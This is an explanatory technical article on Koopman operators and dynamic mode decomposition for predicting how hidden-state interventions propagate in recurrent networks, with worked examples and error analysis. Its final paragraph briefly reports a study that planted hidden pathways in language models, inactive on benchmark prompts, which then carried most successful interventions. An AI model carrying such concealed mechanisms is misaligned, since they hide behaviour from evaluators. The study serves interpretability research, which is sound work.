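# Koopman operators and dynamic mode decomposition for predicting the effects of interventions in recurrent networks

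## What is a linear propagator for a recurrent network?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The items may be words, sensor readings or samples of a heartbeat. At each step the network combines the current hidden state h with the current input x and computes the next hidden state by a nonlinear rule:

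h′ = F(h, x)

The network's trained weights determine F. Naiman and Azencot (2021), in *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, note that the plain recurrent network and its two common gated variants, the LSTM and the GRU, all have this form. A Koopman method replaces F with a single matrix K, the linear propagator. A researcher records hidden states, computes a longer vector of quantities from each one, and fits K to advance this longer vector by one step. K can be useful for predicting the later effects of changing the hidden state now.

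A trajectory is the sequence of hidden states h₀, h₁, h₂, … that the network passes through while it processes one input sequence. An intervention is a deliberate change to the computation that produces a trajectory. A researcher can add a vector δ to the state hₜ and let the network continue, replace the input xₜ with some other x̃ₜ (such as a different word), or change the weights, which replaces F with another rule F̃.

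Changing the input at step t is equivalent to editing the next hidden state. Replacing xₜ with x̃ₜ shifts that state by δ = F(hₜ, x̃ₜ) − F(hₜ, xₜ), which takes one extra evaluation of F to compute, and the network then runs as before. Weight edits are harder to treat this way. They add F̃(h, x) − F(h, x) at every step, where h is the hidden state in the edited run, so the added vector changes with that state. Also, a matrix fitted to the original network describes F, but the edited network follows F̃. From here on, "intervention" without further detail means a vector δ added to the hidden state at one step.

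The intervention effect is a difference between two runs. Run the network once untouched. Run it again with the same weights and the same inputs, but add δ at step t. The effect after k steps is

h̃ₜ₊ₖ − hₜ₊ₖ

where the tilde marks the edited run. At k = 0 this is δ itself. What becomes of it afterwards depends on F, on the inputs that arrive in the meantime, and on the hidden state at the moment of the edit. Take a unit that outputs the hyperbolic tangent of its summed input. If that sum stands at 0, raising it by 0.5 moves the output by 0.46; if it stands at 3, the same push moves the output by 0.003.

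### The Koopman operator

An observable is any function that assigns a number to a hidden state: the value of one unit, the product of two units, the score that the output layer computes for "positive review". Suppose for the moment that the input is constant or absent, so that h′ = F(h). The Koopman operator 𝒦 takes an observable g and returns another observable, namely the value that g will have one step later:

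(𝒦g)(h) = g(F(h))

In other words, 𝒦 composes g with F. It is linear, and the proof takes two lines. For any observables f and g and any numbers α and β,

𝒦(αf + βg)(h) = αf(F(h)) + βg(F(h))
= α(𝒦f)(h) + β(𝒦g)(h)

The proof uses no property of F, so it holds however nonlinear F is. But 𝒦 acts on functions, and the space of functions has infinitely many dimensions. *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems* (Brunton, Budišić and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, describes this as trading a finite-dimensional state space for an infinite-dimensional function space.

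An eigenfunction φ is an observable whose next value is a fixed multiple of its present one, φ(F(h)) = λφ(h), where λ is its eigenvalue. After k steps, its value is λᵏφ(h), which shrinks if |λ| < 1, grows if |λ| > 1, and oscillates if λ is complex. The product of two eigenfunctions is also an eigenfunction, and its eigenvalue is the product of theirs.

To compute anything one needs a finite piece of 𝒦. Choose N observables and stack them into a vector ψ(h); the map ψ is the lift. If the next value of every observable in the set is a linear combination of the same N observables, they span an invariant subspace, and then an N×N matrix K satisfies

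ψ(F(h)) = Kψ(h)

exactly, for every h. Multiplying by K again and again gives the lifted state at any later step. *Intrinsic Structure*, a work on interpretability that treats the layers of a network as time steps, calls invariance "a substantive condition on the dictionary" (*Intrinsic Structure* (2026)), the dictionary being the chosen set of observables. Invariance alone is not enough, either. The constant function 1 spans an invariant subspace for every network there is, with K = 1, and it predicts nothing. For this reason *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems* (2026) also requires the subspace to contain the state, so that one can read the hidden state back off the lifted vector.

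Bernard Koopman introduced the operator in 1931 for Hamiltonian systems, the frictionless systems of classical mechanics (Barandes, 2025, *The History of Hilbert-Space Formulations of Classical Physics*). He treated functions of position and momentum as vectors in a Hilbert space and evolved them by composing them with the motion, as in the definition above.

*Spectral Properties of Dynamical Systems, Model Reduction and Decompositions* (Mezić, 2005) uses the Koopman operator to split motion on an attractor, a set to which nearby trajectories converge, into a time average, a sum of modes that each oscillate at a frequency set by an eigenvalue, and a remainder with a continuous range of frequencies. One can compute the modes from suitably weighted averages of a recorded time series without first solving for the operator. All the eigenvalues have absolute value 1 in this setting, so none of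 the modes decay. But an intervention will often push a network's hidden state off the attractor, and describing its return requires modes that decay. Later work by Mezić and others, reviewed by Brunton and colleagues, extended the theory to systems that lose energy.

Schmid (2010), in *Dynamic mode decomposition of numerical and experimental data*, presented the dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) algorithm, which extracts modes from snapshots of a simulated or measured fluid flow. He demonstrated it on examples including a jet passing between two cylinders. Henningson (2010), in *Description of complex flow behaviour using global dynamic modes*, a commentary in the same journal, stressed that DMD needs only the snapshots and pointed out its connection with the Koopman operator. The observables in DMD are just the coordinates of the state.

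### An example in which the matrix is exact

Take a hidden state with two units, x₁ and x₂, and no input:

x₁′ = 0.9x₁
x₂′ = 0.5x₂ + x₁²

The square makes the rule nonlinear, and no 2×2 matrix reproduces it. The states (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both lead to x₂ = 1, whereas a matrix has to send opposite vectors to opposite vectors. Now add x₁² as a third observable. Its next value is (0.9x₁)² = 0.81x₁², a multiple of itself, so the set (x₁, x₂, x₁²) closes under the matrix

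```
      | 0.9   0     0    |
K  =  | 0     0.5   1    |
      | 0     0     0.81 |
```

Start at (1, 0) and add 0.5 to x₁. Running the nonlinear rule from both starting points gives:

| Step | Unedited (x₁, x₂) | Edited (x₁, x₂) | Effect on x₁ | Effect on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.9, 1) | (1.35, 2.25) | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| 2 | (0.81, 1.31) | (1.215, 2.9475) | 0.405 | 1.6375 |
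| 3 | (0.729, 1.3111) | (1.0935, 2.949975) | 0.3645 | 1.638875 |

The matrix K gives the same numbers without running the nonlinear rule. The difference between the two lifted starting states is (1.5, 0, 2.25) − (1, 0, 1) = (0.5, 0, 1.25). Multiplying this difference by K gives (0.45, 1.25, 1.0125), and multiplying by K again gives (0.405, 1.6375, 0.820125). The second entries, 1.25 and 1.6375, are the effects on x₂ after one step and after two.

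It is important to lift first and subtract afterwards. Lifting δ on its own gives (0.5, 0, 0.25), and the predicted effect on x₂ after one step would be 0.25 instead of 1.25. The third entry of the lifted difference depends on where the edit happens. From (−1, 0), the same push of 0.5 changes x₁² by −0.75, and x₂ goes down. So a single fixed matrix still predicts different effects at different states, and the lift is what makes that possible. (The Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives at the current state, would put the one-step effect from (1, 0) at 1.0.)

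The eigenfunctions of this system are x₁, with eigenvalue 0.9; x₁², with eigenvalue 0.81, which is 0.9 squared by the product rule; and x₂ − x₁²/0.31, with eigenvalue 0.5. The system is one of a family in which one coordinate decays by itself and a polynomial in it drives the other. Brunton, Brunton and colleagues worked out this family in *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2015). Adding the powers that appear in the polynomial to the two coordinates always gives a closed set.

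### Why K is usually an approximation

The example works because the next value of x₁ does not depend on x₂. If x₂ feeds back even slightly, with x₁′ = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂, the dictionary no longer closes. The next value of x₁² then contains x₂², the next value of x₂² contains x₁⁴, and the list of powers never ends. In a recurrent network, almost every unit feeds back into almost every other. If the units use hyperbolic tangents, the next value of a unit is already a new function, the tanh of a weighted sum. Adding that function to the dictionary introduces another, because its own next value is the tanh of a weighted sum of tanhs, and so on. For most networks, nobody knows a finite set of observables that contains the state and closes.

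A system with several isolated fixed points (states that the rule leaves unchanged) can have an exact finite lift that contains the state. Brunton and colleagues claimed in 2015 that this was impossible for any system with more than one fixed point, on the grounds that a finite linear system has only one. But a linear system can also have a whole line or plane of fixed points, and the lifted states, which form a curved surface in the larger space, may cross that plane at a few separate points. Arathoon and Kvalheim (2023), in *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria*, constructed smooth continuous-time systems in two or more dimensions that have such a lift and any chosen finite number of isolated fixed points. *Linearizability of flows by embeddings* (2023) also remarks on the confusion in the literature and gives narrower conditions under which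 isolated fixed points do rule out a smooth lift. The counterexamples were built for the purpose, though, and don't help anyone find the lift for a network trained on film reviews.

So in practice K is a compromise. The next values of the chosen observables partly stick out of the space those observables span, and K keeps the part that lies inside, usually by a least-squares fit to recorded hidden states. What it leaves out is a remainder r(h):

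ψ(F(h)) = Kψ(h) + r(h)

A good fit makes r small on the recorded trajectories. An intervention may put the network in a state far from all of them, where a good fit alone does not guarantee that r is small.

If an input u is added to the first equation of the example, so that x₁′ = 0.9x₁ + u, the next value of x₁² includes the term 1.8x₁u. No fixed matrix acting on the three observables can produce this product of state and input. Naiman and Azencot discard the inputs and fit K to the hidden states alone. *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) fits an LSTM using DMD with control, which has a separate matrix for the input.

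### Why not just rerun the network?

Anyone who has the weights can compute an intervention's effect exactly by running the network twice, once with the intervention and once without. A fitted matrix can at best match that result, and it requires recordings and a choice of observables, so using one needs a justification.

One reason is that rerunning the network gives the effect of an edit but doesn't explain it. In the table above, the effect on x₂ grows for three steps and then falls. The eigenfunctions explain this pattern. The edit changes x₁² by 1.25, and the effect on x₂ after k steps is (1.25/0.31)(0.81ᵏ − 0.5ᵏ), a slow decay minus a fast one. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control* (2026) uses the general form of this decomposition, in which the future of an observable is a sum of terms, each with its own eigenvalue. The eigenvalues also give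 time scales. Naiman and Azencot define the memory horizon of a mode as log ε / log |λ|, the number of steps it takes to shrink to a fraction ε of its size. With ε = 0.01, an eigenvalue of 0.9 gives about 44 steps and an eigenvalue of 0.5 about 7. This kind of description is useful even when the weights are known. *Generalization Analysis* fits a linear model to an LSTM because the LSTM is hard to interpret, even though all its functions are known.

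Another reason to use a linear propagator is that one may want to try many edits. Suppose we want to predict how an edit changes one output score 100 steps later. Rerunning a plain network of 256 units takes about 100 × 256², or 6.6 million, multiplications per edit for the recurrent weights alone. With a fitted K, one can multiply the row vector that reads out the score by K¹⁰⁰ once and reuse the result for every edit. Each edit then takes only the lift plus one multiplication per observable, perhaps a thousand multiplications in all if the observables are easy to compute. For a small network this saving may matter little, because a modern processor can rerun thousands of edited copies in parallel. It matters more with long horizons, large networks, or a search over millions of candidate edits.

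A linear model also makes it easier to work backwards from a desired effect to an edit. Suppose x₂ in the example should be 1 higher after two steps. The second row of K² is (0, 0.25, 1.31), so the edit has to satisfy 0.25 × (change in x₂) + 1.31 × (change in x₁²) = 1. Adding 4 to x₂ satisfies this, as does the much smaller edit of adding about 0.328 to x₁. Finding the second edit requires a square root, because the equation gives the change in x₁² rather than in x₁. With a large dictionary, there may be no state that produces the required changes, because most vectors in the lifted space do not correspond to any state. Control engineers solve the same kind of problem when they choose inputs to steer a system. Brunton and colleagues designed a controller from an exact three-observable model, and it reduced the cost function to about a third of its value under a standard controller based on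 linearising at the fixed point. For a recurrent network, an alternative is to search for the edit by gradient descent through the network itself.

Rerunning the network is better when there are only a few edits or the exact number matters. It is also better for large edits that move the state outside the recorded region, and for weight edits, because the old K describes the network before its weights changed. Even in a large search, it makes sense to rerun the network on the candidates shortlisted using K.

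Someone who has recordings but no weights cannot rerun the network, so a model fitted to the recordings is the only way to predict an intervention's effect. A company may release logged hidden states without the model, or the recurrent network may be brain tissue under electrodes. *Linearizing and Forecasting*, a work on digital twins of the brain, builds on the same operator. Nobody can check the predicted effect against the true one unless the recordings happen to include disturbances or someone can go back and disturb the system.

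## How is the operator fitted to recorded hidden states?

Fitting K requires many examples of a hidden state h and the state h′ that followed it. Suppose for now that the network has no input, or the same input at every step. A researcher starts it from many different hidden states, runs it for several steps from each, and collects the pairs (h, h′) in two matrices, X and Y. Column i of X is the h of the i-th pair, and column i of Y is its h′. With n units and M pairs, both matrices are n × M.

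The pairs can come from any number of trajectories. DMD originally took a single unbroken time series, but Tu, Rowley and colleagues (2013), in *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, redefined it for arbitrary pairs. It is a mistake to pair the last state of one trajectory with the first state of the next. Naiman and Azencot ran a 256-unit GRU on 64 film reviews, each padded to 1,000 steps, which gives 64 × 999 = 63,936 pairs.

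The next step is to centre the data by subtracting the mean μ₁ of X's columns from X and the mean μ₂ of Y's columns from Y. This helps because a matrix always maps the zero vector to itself, but a network left alone may settle at a nonzero state h*, near which its dynamics are approximately h′ − h* = K(h − h*). Hirsh, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Centering Data Improves the Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, show that centring gives the same K as fitting h′ = Kh + b with a free offset b, and that b = μ₂ − Kμ₁. Subtracting one overall mean from both matrices is nearly equivalent if the states keep moving around the same region, but not if the trajectories are short and decaying. With a nonlinear dictionary, including the constant function 1 has the same effect as the offset.

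Researchers also commonly divide each unit's activity by its standard deviation. This scaling affects the predictions when the fit is truncated or penalised, but not in a plain least-squares fit with enough data, because the regression coefficients compensate for it.

Now apply the lift ψ to every column, which turns X and Y into two N × M matrices, Ψ_X and Ψ_Y, where N is the number of observables. K is the matrix that minimises the total squared one-step error,

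Σᵢ |ψ(hᵢ′) − Kψ(hᵢ)|²

In DMD the lift leaves the state as it is, and the solution is

K = YX⁺

where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, a stand-in for the inverse that exists for every matrix. If several matrices fit equally well, this formula picks the one whose squared entries have the smallest sum. That happens whenever there are fewer pairs than units. As Tu and colleagues point out, K then reproduces linearly independent recorded states exactly, even if the rule behind them is nonlinear, so a perfect fit to 200 pairs from a 256-unit network is no evidence of anything.

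Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley (2014), in *A Data-Driven Approximation of the Koopman Operator*, introduced extended DMD (EDMD), which allows any dictionary. It uses two N × N matrices of averages, with ᵀ denoting the transpose:

G = (1/M) Σᵢ ψ(hᵢ)ψ(hᵢ)ᵀ
A = (1/M) Σᵢ ψ(hᵢ′)ψ(hᵢ)ᵀ
K = AG⁺

Entry (j, l) of the Gram matrix G is the average product of observables j and l over the recorded states. Entry (j, l) of A is the average product of observable j one step later and observable l at the current step. (Williams and colleagues write the lifted state as a row, so their K is the transpose of this one.) Neither matrix grows with M, so one can accumulate the averages one pair at a time without storing the recordings. If ψ(h) = h, then AG⁺ = YX⁺, and EDMD reduces to DMD.

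The last step is to find a matrix C that maps the lifted state back to the hidden state. If the observables include the units themselves, C selects them. Otherwise, another regression gives C = XΨ_X⁺, and any error in that regression carries over to the forecast. The forecast k steps ahead is CKᵏψ(h₀), after which one undoes the centring and scaling.

### A fit with two units

Take again the rule x₁′ = 0.9x₁, x₂′ = 0.5x₂ + x₁², start at (1, 0), and record four states. They make three pairs:

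```
X = | 1   0.9   0.81 |      Y = | 0.9   0.81   0.729  |
    | 0   1     1.31 |          | 1     1.31   1.3111 |
```

This rule has a fixed point at zero, so the example skips the centring. The products that DMD needs are

```
XXᵀ = | 2.4661   1.9611 |      YXᵀ = | 2.2195   1.7650 |
      | 1.9611   2.7161 |            | 3.2410   3.0275 |
```

and multiplying YXᵀ by the inverse of XXᵀ gives

```
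K = | 0.9     0     |
    | 1.005   0.389 |
```

On the recorded pairs, the matrix predicts x₂ to within 1.3%, giving 1.005, 1.293 and 1.324 against true values of 1, 1.31 and 1.311. But from (−1, 0) it predicts x₂ = −1.005, when the true value is +1. The least-squares fit uses x₁ in place of x₁², which works only while x₁ stays near 1.

With x₁² as a third observable, Ψ_X is an invertible 3×3 matrix, and the same three pairs give the exact K for this rule. Its eigenvalues are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81, whereas DMD gave 0.9 and 0.389.

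### Decay times and frequencies

Each eigenvalue has the form λ = |λ|e^(iθ). The magnitude |λ| determines the mode's decay time, which is the memory horizon log ε / log |λ| from earlier. The angle θ is the mode's frequency in radians per step, so the mode completes a cycle every 2π/θ steps.

Naiman and Azencot's GRU had four eigenvalues larger than 0.99 in absolute value: 0.9999, 0.9965 and the complex pair 0.9942 ± 0.0035i. For the pair, |λ| is 0.99421, so the mode decays to 1% of its initial size (ε = 0.01) in 4.605/0.00581, or about 793 steps. The angle is 0.00352 radians, so a full cycle takes about 1,785 steps. It is hard to call this mode an oscillation based on the recordings, because it has mostly decayed before half a cycle and no review is long enough to show a full one.

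An eigenvalue of 0.9999 has a decay time of about 46,000 steps, and 0.9998 has half that. In runs of 1,000 steps, these eigenvalues are hard to distinguish from each other or from 1. Decay times are therefore least reliable for the slowest modes, which are often of most interest.

### Choosing the rank and the penalty

The singular value decomposition (SVD) of Ψ_X is UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions in the lifted space, and the singular values on the diagonal of Σ measure how far the recorded states extend along each. In the three-observable example, the singular values are 2.52, 0.95 and 0.015. The last direction is nearly x₁ − x₁², which barely varied because x₁ ranged only from 1 to 0.81. The pseudoinverse divides by the singular values, so it can magnify an error along that direction about 67 times.

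Truncation keeps only the p largest singular values. With U, Σ and V cut down accordingly, the fit becomes a p × p matrix

K̃ = UᵀΨ_YVΣ⁻¹

that acts on the coordinates Uᵀψ(h). For centred DMD data these coordinates are the principal components of the hidden states, which is the basis that Naiman and Azencot used. According to *Another look at Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2024), people usually choose p by looking at where the singular values drop off.

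That rule can fail for interventions. Truncating the example to p = 2 still reproduces all three recorded steps to within 0.01, but from (−1, 0) the truncated matrix predicts roughly (0, −0.05) instead of the true (−0.9, 1). The dropped direction had little effect on the recorded trajectory but has a large effect elsewhere. In *Characterizing and correcting for the effect of sensor noise*, Dawson, Hemati and colleagues (2015) similarly point out that the modes driving the dynamics of a fluid flow may differ from those with the most energy.

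A ridge penalty is a gentler alternative. It adds α times the sum of the squared entries of K to the squared error, and the solution becomes

K = Ψ_YΨ_Xᵀ(Ψ_XΨ_Xᵀ + αI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. This multiplies the fit along a direction with singular value σ by σ²/(σ² + α). With α = 0.01, the three factors in the example are 0.998, 0.989 and 0.022, so the ridge almost removes the weak direction and slightly shrinks the others. Even slight shrinkage can matter. If a mode with eigenvalue 0.999 lost 1.1% per step in this way, its decay time would fall from about 4,600 steps to about 380.

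Some of this trouble comes from the form of the dictionary. Fassler, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Data Error Bounds for Approximating the Koopman Operator*, fitted a one-variable chaotic map with growing sets of polynomials. With plain powers (x, x², x³ and so on), the fit became numerically unstable at around 4,000 samples, when the highest power was about 20. It stayed stable with Legendre and Chebyshev polynomials, which span the same functions but overlap much less.

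Fassler and colleagues also tried penalties that push most entries of K to zero. On a ten-variable model of the atmosphere, one such method reached an error of about 0.01 with 420 samples, while ordinary EDMD needed 100,000. This improvement depends on K being sparse, which is less likely for a densely connected recurrent network.

### From one step to many

A small one-step error can become a large error in a rollout, where the model runs on its own predictions. If r(h) is again the remainder that K leaves out, and eₖ is the error in the lifted state after k steps, then

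eₖ₊₁ = Keₖ + r(hₖ)

Each prediction step propagates the old error and adds a new one. For a single mode with a constant one-step error of 0.01, the total error never exceeds 0.02 if the eigenvalue is 0.5, but it reaches 0.63 after 100 steps and approaches 1 if the eigenvalue is 0.99. Slow modes, which carry information the longest, therefore accumulate the most error.

The two-unit DMD fit has a mild form of this problem. Rolled out from (1, 0), it predicts x₂ = 0.686 after ten steps, but the true value is 0.389. In the fitted model, x₂ eventually decays by a factor of 0.9 per step, like x₁, when it should decay by a factor of 0.81, like x₁².

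One remedy is to train on several steps at once, minimising the error of Kʲψ(h) for every j from 1 up to some horizon. The powers of K make this problem non-convex, so there is no formula for the solution and a search may get stuck in a local minimum. The one-step K is a sensible starting point. Dawson and colleagues discuss optimized DMD, which fits a whole sequence and should resist noise better, but they warn that the non-convexity may limit its use. Another option is to fit a separate matrix for each horizon by ordinary least squares. This avoids compounding errors, but a single set of eigenvalues no longer describes all horizons.

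The fit should be tested on whole trajectories held out from training. Holding out random pairs instead makes the test error too low, because neighbouring states in a trajectory are nearly identical and the test set would contain near-copies of the training set. The means and scales should be computed from the training trajectories alone. One can then use a second group of trajectories to choose the rank and the penalty, preferably by rollout error, and a third to compute the reported score.

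One-step accuracy should also be compared with a baseline that predicts no change. If the hidden state moves by 1% per step, that baseline has an error of only 1%. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) fitted linear maps to the activations of a robot-control model. They predicted the change between states because predicting the next state would have been trivial.

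### Noise makes memories look short

Least squares treats the recorded states in X as exact and attributes all error to Y. If X contains noise too, the fitted matrix is too small. For a single mode whose signal has variance s², noise of variance σ² in the recordings turns an eigenvalue λ into about

λ · s²/(s² + σ²)

Suppose the true eigenvalue is 0.99 and the noise has a tenth of the signal's standard deviation. The fitted eigenvalue is then about 0.980, and the decay time drops from 458 steps to 230. More data doesn't reduce this error, because the factor doesn't depend on the number of pairs. Dawson and colleagues derived the matrix version of this result and found that noise biases weak modes most. When they fitted DMD to measurements of water flowing past a cylinder, it predicted that regular oscillations in the wake would die away.

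Two of the corrections don't require knowing how strong the noise is. One fits K forwards in time, from X to Y, and another matrix B backwards, from Y to X. The noise shrinks both, so B⁻¹ is too large by about as much as K is too small, and the square root of KB⁻¹ is close to the true matrix. The backward fit is difficult for networks that quickly lose information about past states, because it has to recover information that has almost vanished. Restricting the fit to the leading principal components first reduces this problem. The other correction, total least squares, allows for errors in both X and Y.

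Measurement noise is negligible when a researcher saves an artificial network's hidden states at full precision. It matters for states stored in a coarse number format and for recordings from brains. In EDMD, noise also affects the observables. For example, if the noise has mean zero and variance σ², the square of a noisy value is too high by σ² on average.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

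The tutorial *Koopman operator theory* (Mezić, Cortés and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes estimation error, which comes from having too few samples, from projection error, which comes from having too small a dictionary.

Williams and colleagues showed that the estimation error vanishes as the number of pairs M grows, if the recorded states are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. K then approaches the best approximation to the Koopman operator within the dictionary, meaning the one with the smallest mean squared error over that distribution. The estimation error falls in proportion to 1/√M, so halving it takes four times as many pairs. Collecting more pairs does not remove the projection error.

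In *On Convergence of Extended Dynamic Mode Decomposition to the Koopman Operator*, Korda and Mezić (2017) let the dictionary grow as well. They assume the observables come from an orthonormal basis, a set of mutually uncorrelated functions that can approximate any observable with a finite mean square. They also assume the Koopman operator is bounded, meaning that one step multiplies the root-mean-square size of an observable by at most a fixed factor. If the number of samples M goes to infinity first and the number of observables N afterwards, the forecasts converge to the true values over any finite number of steps.

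The proof uses the same recursion as the rollout error. At each step, the bound on the old error grows by the factor just mentioned, and a new error is added. For 256 units that all shrink by 10% per step, with states drawn uniformly from a ball, that factor is about 700,000. This is a worst case over all observables, and real forecasts do far better, but the theorem gives little assurance about any particular N. The theorem also concerns average error over the sampled distribution, so it doesn't cover edits that move states outside that distribution.

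The guarantee for eigenvalues is weaker, because Korda and Mezić could not rule out that some fitted eigenvalues converge to values that are not eigenvalues of the operator. In their test on the map x′ = 2x² − 1, with polynomials up to degree eight, 100 samples gave forecasts about as good as unlimited data would, but accurate eigenvalues required far more samples. A fitted K may therefore forecast well but give the wrong decay times.

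*Finite-data error bounds for Koopman-based prediction and control* (2021) bounds the error for a finite number of samples, with a chosen probability that the bound holds. According to *An overview of Koopman-based control* (2025), the number of samples needed grows as N² divided by the allowed failure probability and by the square of the allowed error. For 256 observables, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, this is about 130 million samples, times a constant. Naiman and Azencot had 63,936 pairs. A much smaller sample than the bound requires may be enough in practice, because the bound is derived from Chebyshev's inequality, which is usually pessimistic.

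Fassler and colleagues prove the 1/√M rate for deterministic and random systems, assuming independent samples and an orthonormal dictionary. They get faster rates if the dictionary grows with the data and the observables remain very smooth after one step of the dynamics.

Independence is a strong assumption for hidden states because successive states in a trajectory resemble each other. For a mode with eigenvalue 0.9965, a 1,000-step review provides only about as much information as two to four independent samples. Some theorems instead assume ergodicity, meaning that one long trajectory visits each region in proportion to its probability under the distribution. The 2021 bounds for this case also require the operator's effects to decay exponentially. *Variance representations and convergence rates for data-driven approximations of Koopman operators* (2024) calls such conditions restrictive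 and derives convergence rates for both independent and ergodic sampling.

Ergodic sampling is of little use for a network that settles to a fixed point. A long run spends almost all its time there, so the recordings contain very little about how the network returns after a perturbation. For anyone who can run the network, it is better to draw starting states independently from the region of interest and record one step from each.

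## How does a fitted operator predict the effect of an intervention?

To predict an intervention's effect, make two forecasts and subtract one from the other. Let h be the hidden state just before the edit. The model forecasts the unedited run as CKᵏψ(h) and the edited run as CKᵏψ(h + δ), so the predicted effect after k steps is

C Kᵏ (ψ(h + δ) − ψ(h))

Any constant offset from centring cancels. If the fit used scaled activities, δ must be scaled the same way and the prediction scaled back afterwards.

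Some of the model's error cancels as well. Let Δₖ be the true difference between the two lifted states after k steps, and r the remainder that K leaves out. Then

Δₖ₊₁ = KΔₖ + r(h̃ₖ) − r(hₖ)

The prediction is wrong only if the remainder differs between the two runs. A model that misses the same drift in both runs makes bad forecasts but still predicts the effect correctly. A model can also forecast every recorded run perfectly and still get the effect of an edit wrong.

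The mode decomposition in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control* gives another form of the same prediction:

Σᵢ λᵢᵏ (φᵢ(h + δ) − φᵢ(h)) vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the pattern of hidden-state activity associated with eigenfunction φᵢ. An edit has a lasting effect only if it changes the value of an eigenfunction whose eigenvalue has an absolute value near or above 1.

In plain DMD, ψ(h + δ) − ψ(h) is δ, so the predicted effect is CKᵏδ. DMD therefore predicts the same effect for an edit whatever the state h, and doubling the edit doubles the predicted effect. In the earlier example with x₁² in its rule, the fitted DMD matrix predicts that adding 0.5 to x₁ raises x₂ by 0.50 one step later, but the true effect is +1.25 from the state (1, 0) and −0.75 from (−1, 0).

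Nonlinear observables avoid this, as x₁² did in the exact fit. Adding δ to x₁ changes x₁² by 2x₁δ + δ², so the predicted effect depends on x₁ and is not proportional to δ. The same edit changes the product x₁x₂ by δx₂, so its effect also depends on the second unit. LSTMs and GRUs contain many such products, because their gates multiply one signal by another.

### Scoring a predicted effect

The relative effect error is the length of the error divided by the length of the true effect:

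|predicted effect − true effect| / |true effect|

The score for a set of edits is the square root of the sum of the squared numerator lengths divided by the sum of the squared denominator lengths. Predicting no effect scores exactly 1, so a model that scores above 1 is less accurate than assuming the edits do nothing. In the example above, DMD scores 0.56 from (1, 0) and 1.43 from (−1, 0).

The forecast error on the edited run is a poor measure of how well a model predicts an intervention's effect, because the effect is often small compared with the hidden state. If the hidden state has length 10 and the effect has length 0.1, a model that leaves out the edit but is otherwise exact still forecasts the edited state to within 1%.

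As an effect fades, the denominator approaches zero and the score for a single edit can become very large. Pooling many edits at each horizon makes the score more stable, but the largest effects then dominate it.

### Why unperturbed recordings may not be enough

Suppose a network has two units, each of which follows h′ = 0.9h, and that the two units are equal in every recorded state. All the pairs have the form (a, a) → (0.9a, 0.9a). Any matrix whose rows each sum to 0.9 fits them perfectly, and the minimum-norm solution is

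```
K = | 0.45  0.45 |
    | 0.45  0.45 |
```

Adding 1 to the first unit has a true effect of (0.9, 0) one step later, but the model predicts (0.45, 0.45). The relative effect error is 0.71 at this and every later step, even though the model forecasts the unedited runs without error. More recordings of the same kind would not reduce the effect error.

*Identification of linear time-invariant systems with Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Heiland and Unger, 2021) proves the general version for a linear rule h′ = Ah. DMD returns K = AP, where P is the perpendicular projection onto the space spanned by the recorded states. K therefore removes the part of δ outside this space before applying A. In the example, P turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5). If the rule maps the space into itself, predictions for edits inside the space are exact at every horizon.

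Heiland and Unger also show that changing the coordinates before the fit can alter predictions outside this space but not inside it. If we multiply the second unit's recorded values by ten before the fit, the predicted effect of adding 1 to the first unit falls from (0.45, 0.45) to about (0.009, 0.009) in the original units. The prediction depends on this arbitrary choice of scale because the recordings contain no information about the edit.

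Measurement noise can hide the problem. If each unit's recording has a little independent noise, the two units are never exactly equal and the least-squares solution is unique. But the difference between the units is only noise, which doesn't predict the next step, so with enough data the fit converges to almost the same wrong matrix.

If the dictionary is nonlinear, the recordings have to vary in every direction of the lifted space. Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Certificates of Data Quality and Regression Identifiability for Koopman Identification*, gives the example of four states, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). They are well spread out, but x₁x₂ is zero in all of them. A minimum-norm fit would assign x₁x₂ no influence, and would miss whatever it contributes after an edit from (1, 0) to (1, 1). Wu recommends standardising the observables and checking the smallest eigenvalue of their Gram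 matrix. If it is near zero, some combination of observables hardly varied. A large eigenvalue guarantees only that the one-step regression is stable, and the dictionary may still be inadequate.

One can also check a particular edit by calculating what fraction of ψ(h + δ) − ψ(h) lies outside the span of the recorded lifted states. In the two-unit example this fraction is 0.71. A fraction near zero is necessary for a reliable prediction but not sufficient, because the edited state may be far from the recorded ones even if the span includes it. The prediction's accuracy then depends on whether the dictionary is right. For example, the exact three-observable fit used states with x₁ between 0.81 and 1, and it works just as well at x₁ = −1. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) prove in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* that black-box models without suitable structural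 assumptions generally fail to generalise to unobserved regions of state space. A dictionary is a structural assumption, but nobody knows whether it is suitable for a trained network.

Common edits move states out of the recorded region. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r, and an edit replaces one coordinate of a state with the same coordinate of another. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, point out that the result can lie r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They prove that for almost any region other than a box aligned with the coordinates, some such swap produces a state outside it. They also found that three popular ways of editing a network's activity produced states that differed measurably from natural ones.

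Leaving the region is harmless if the change doesn't affect the later computation, but it can activate parts of the network that natural inputs never use. Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways in language models that stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt, and then applied distributed alignment search, which trains an intervention to produce an expected answer. When one type of pathway was present during training, 81–100% of the successful interventions on a gender task worked mainly through the planted pathways. A matrix fitted to natural runs could not have represented these pathways, because they had no effect on the recordings.

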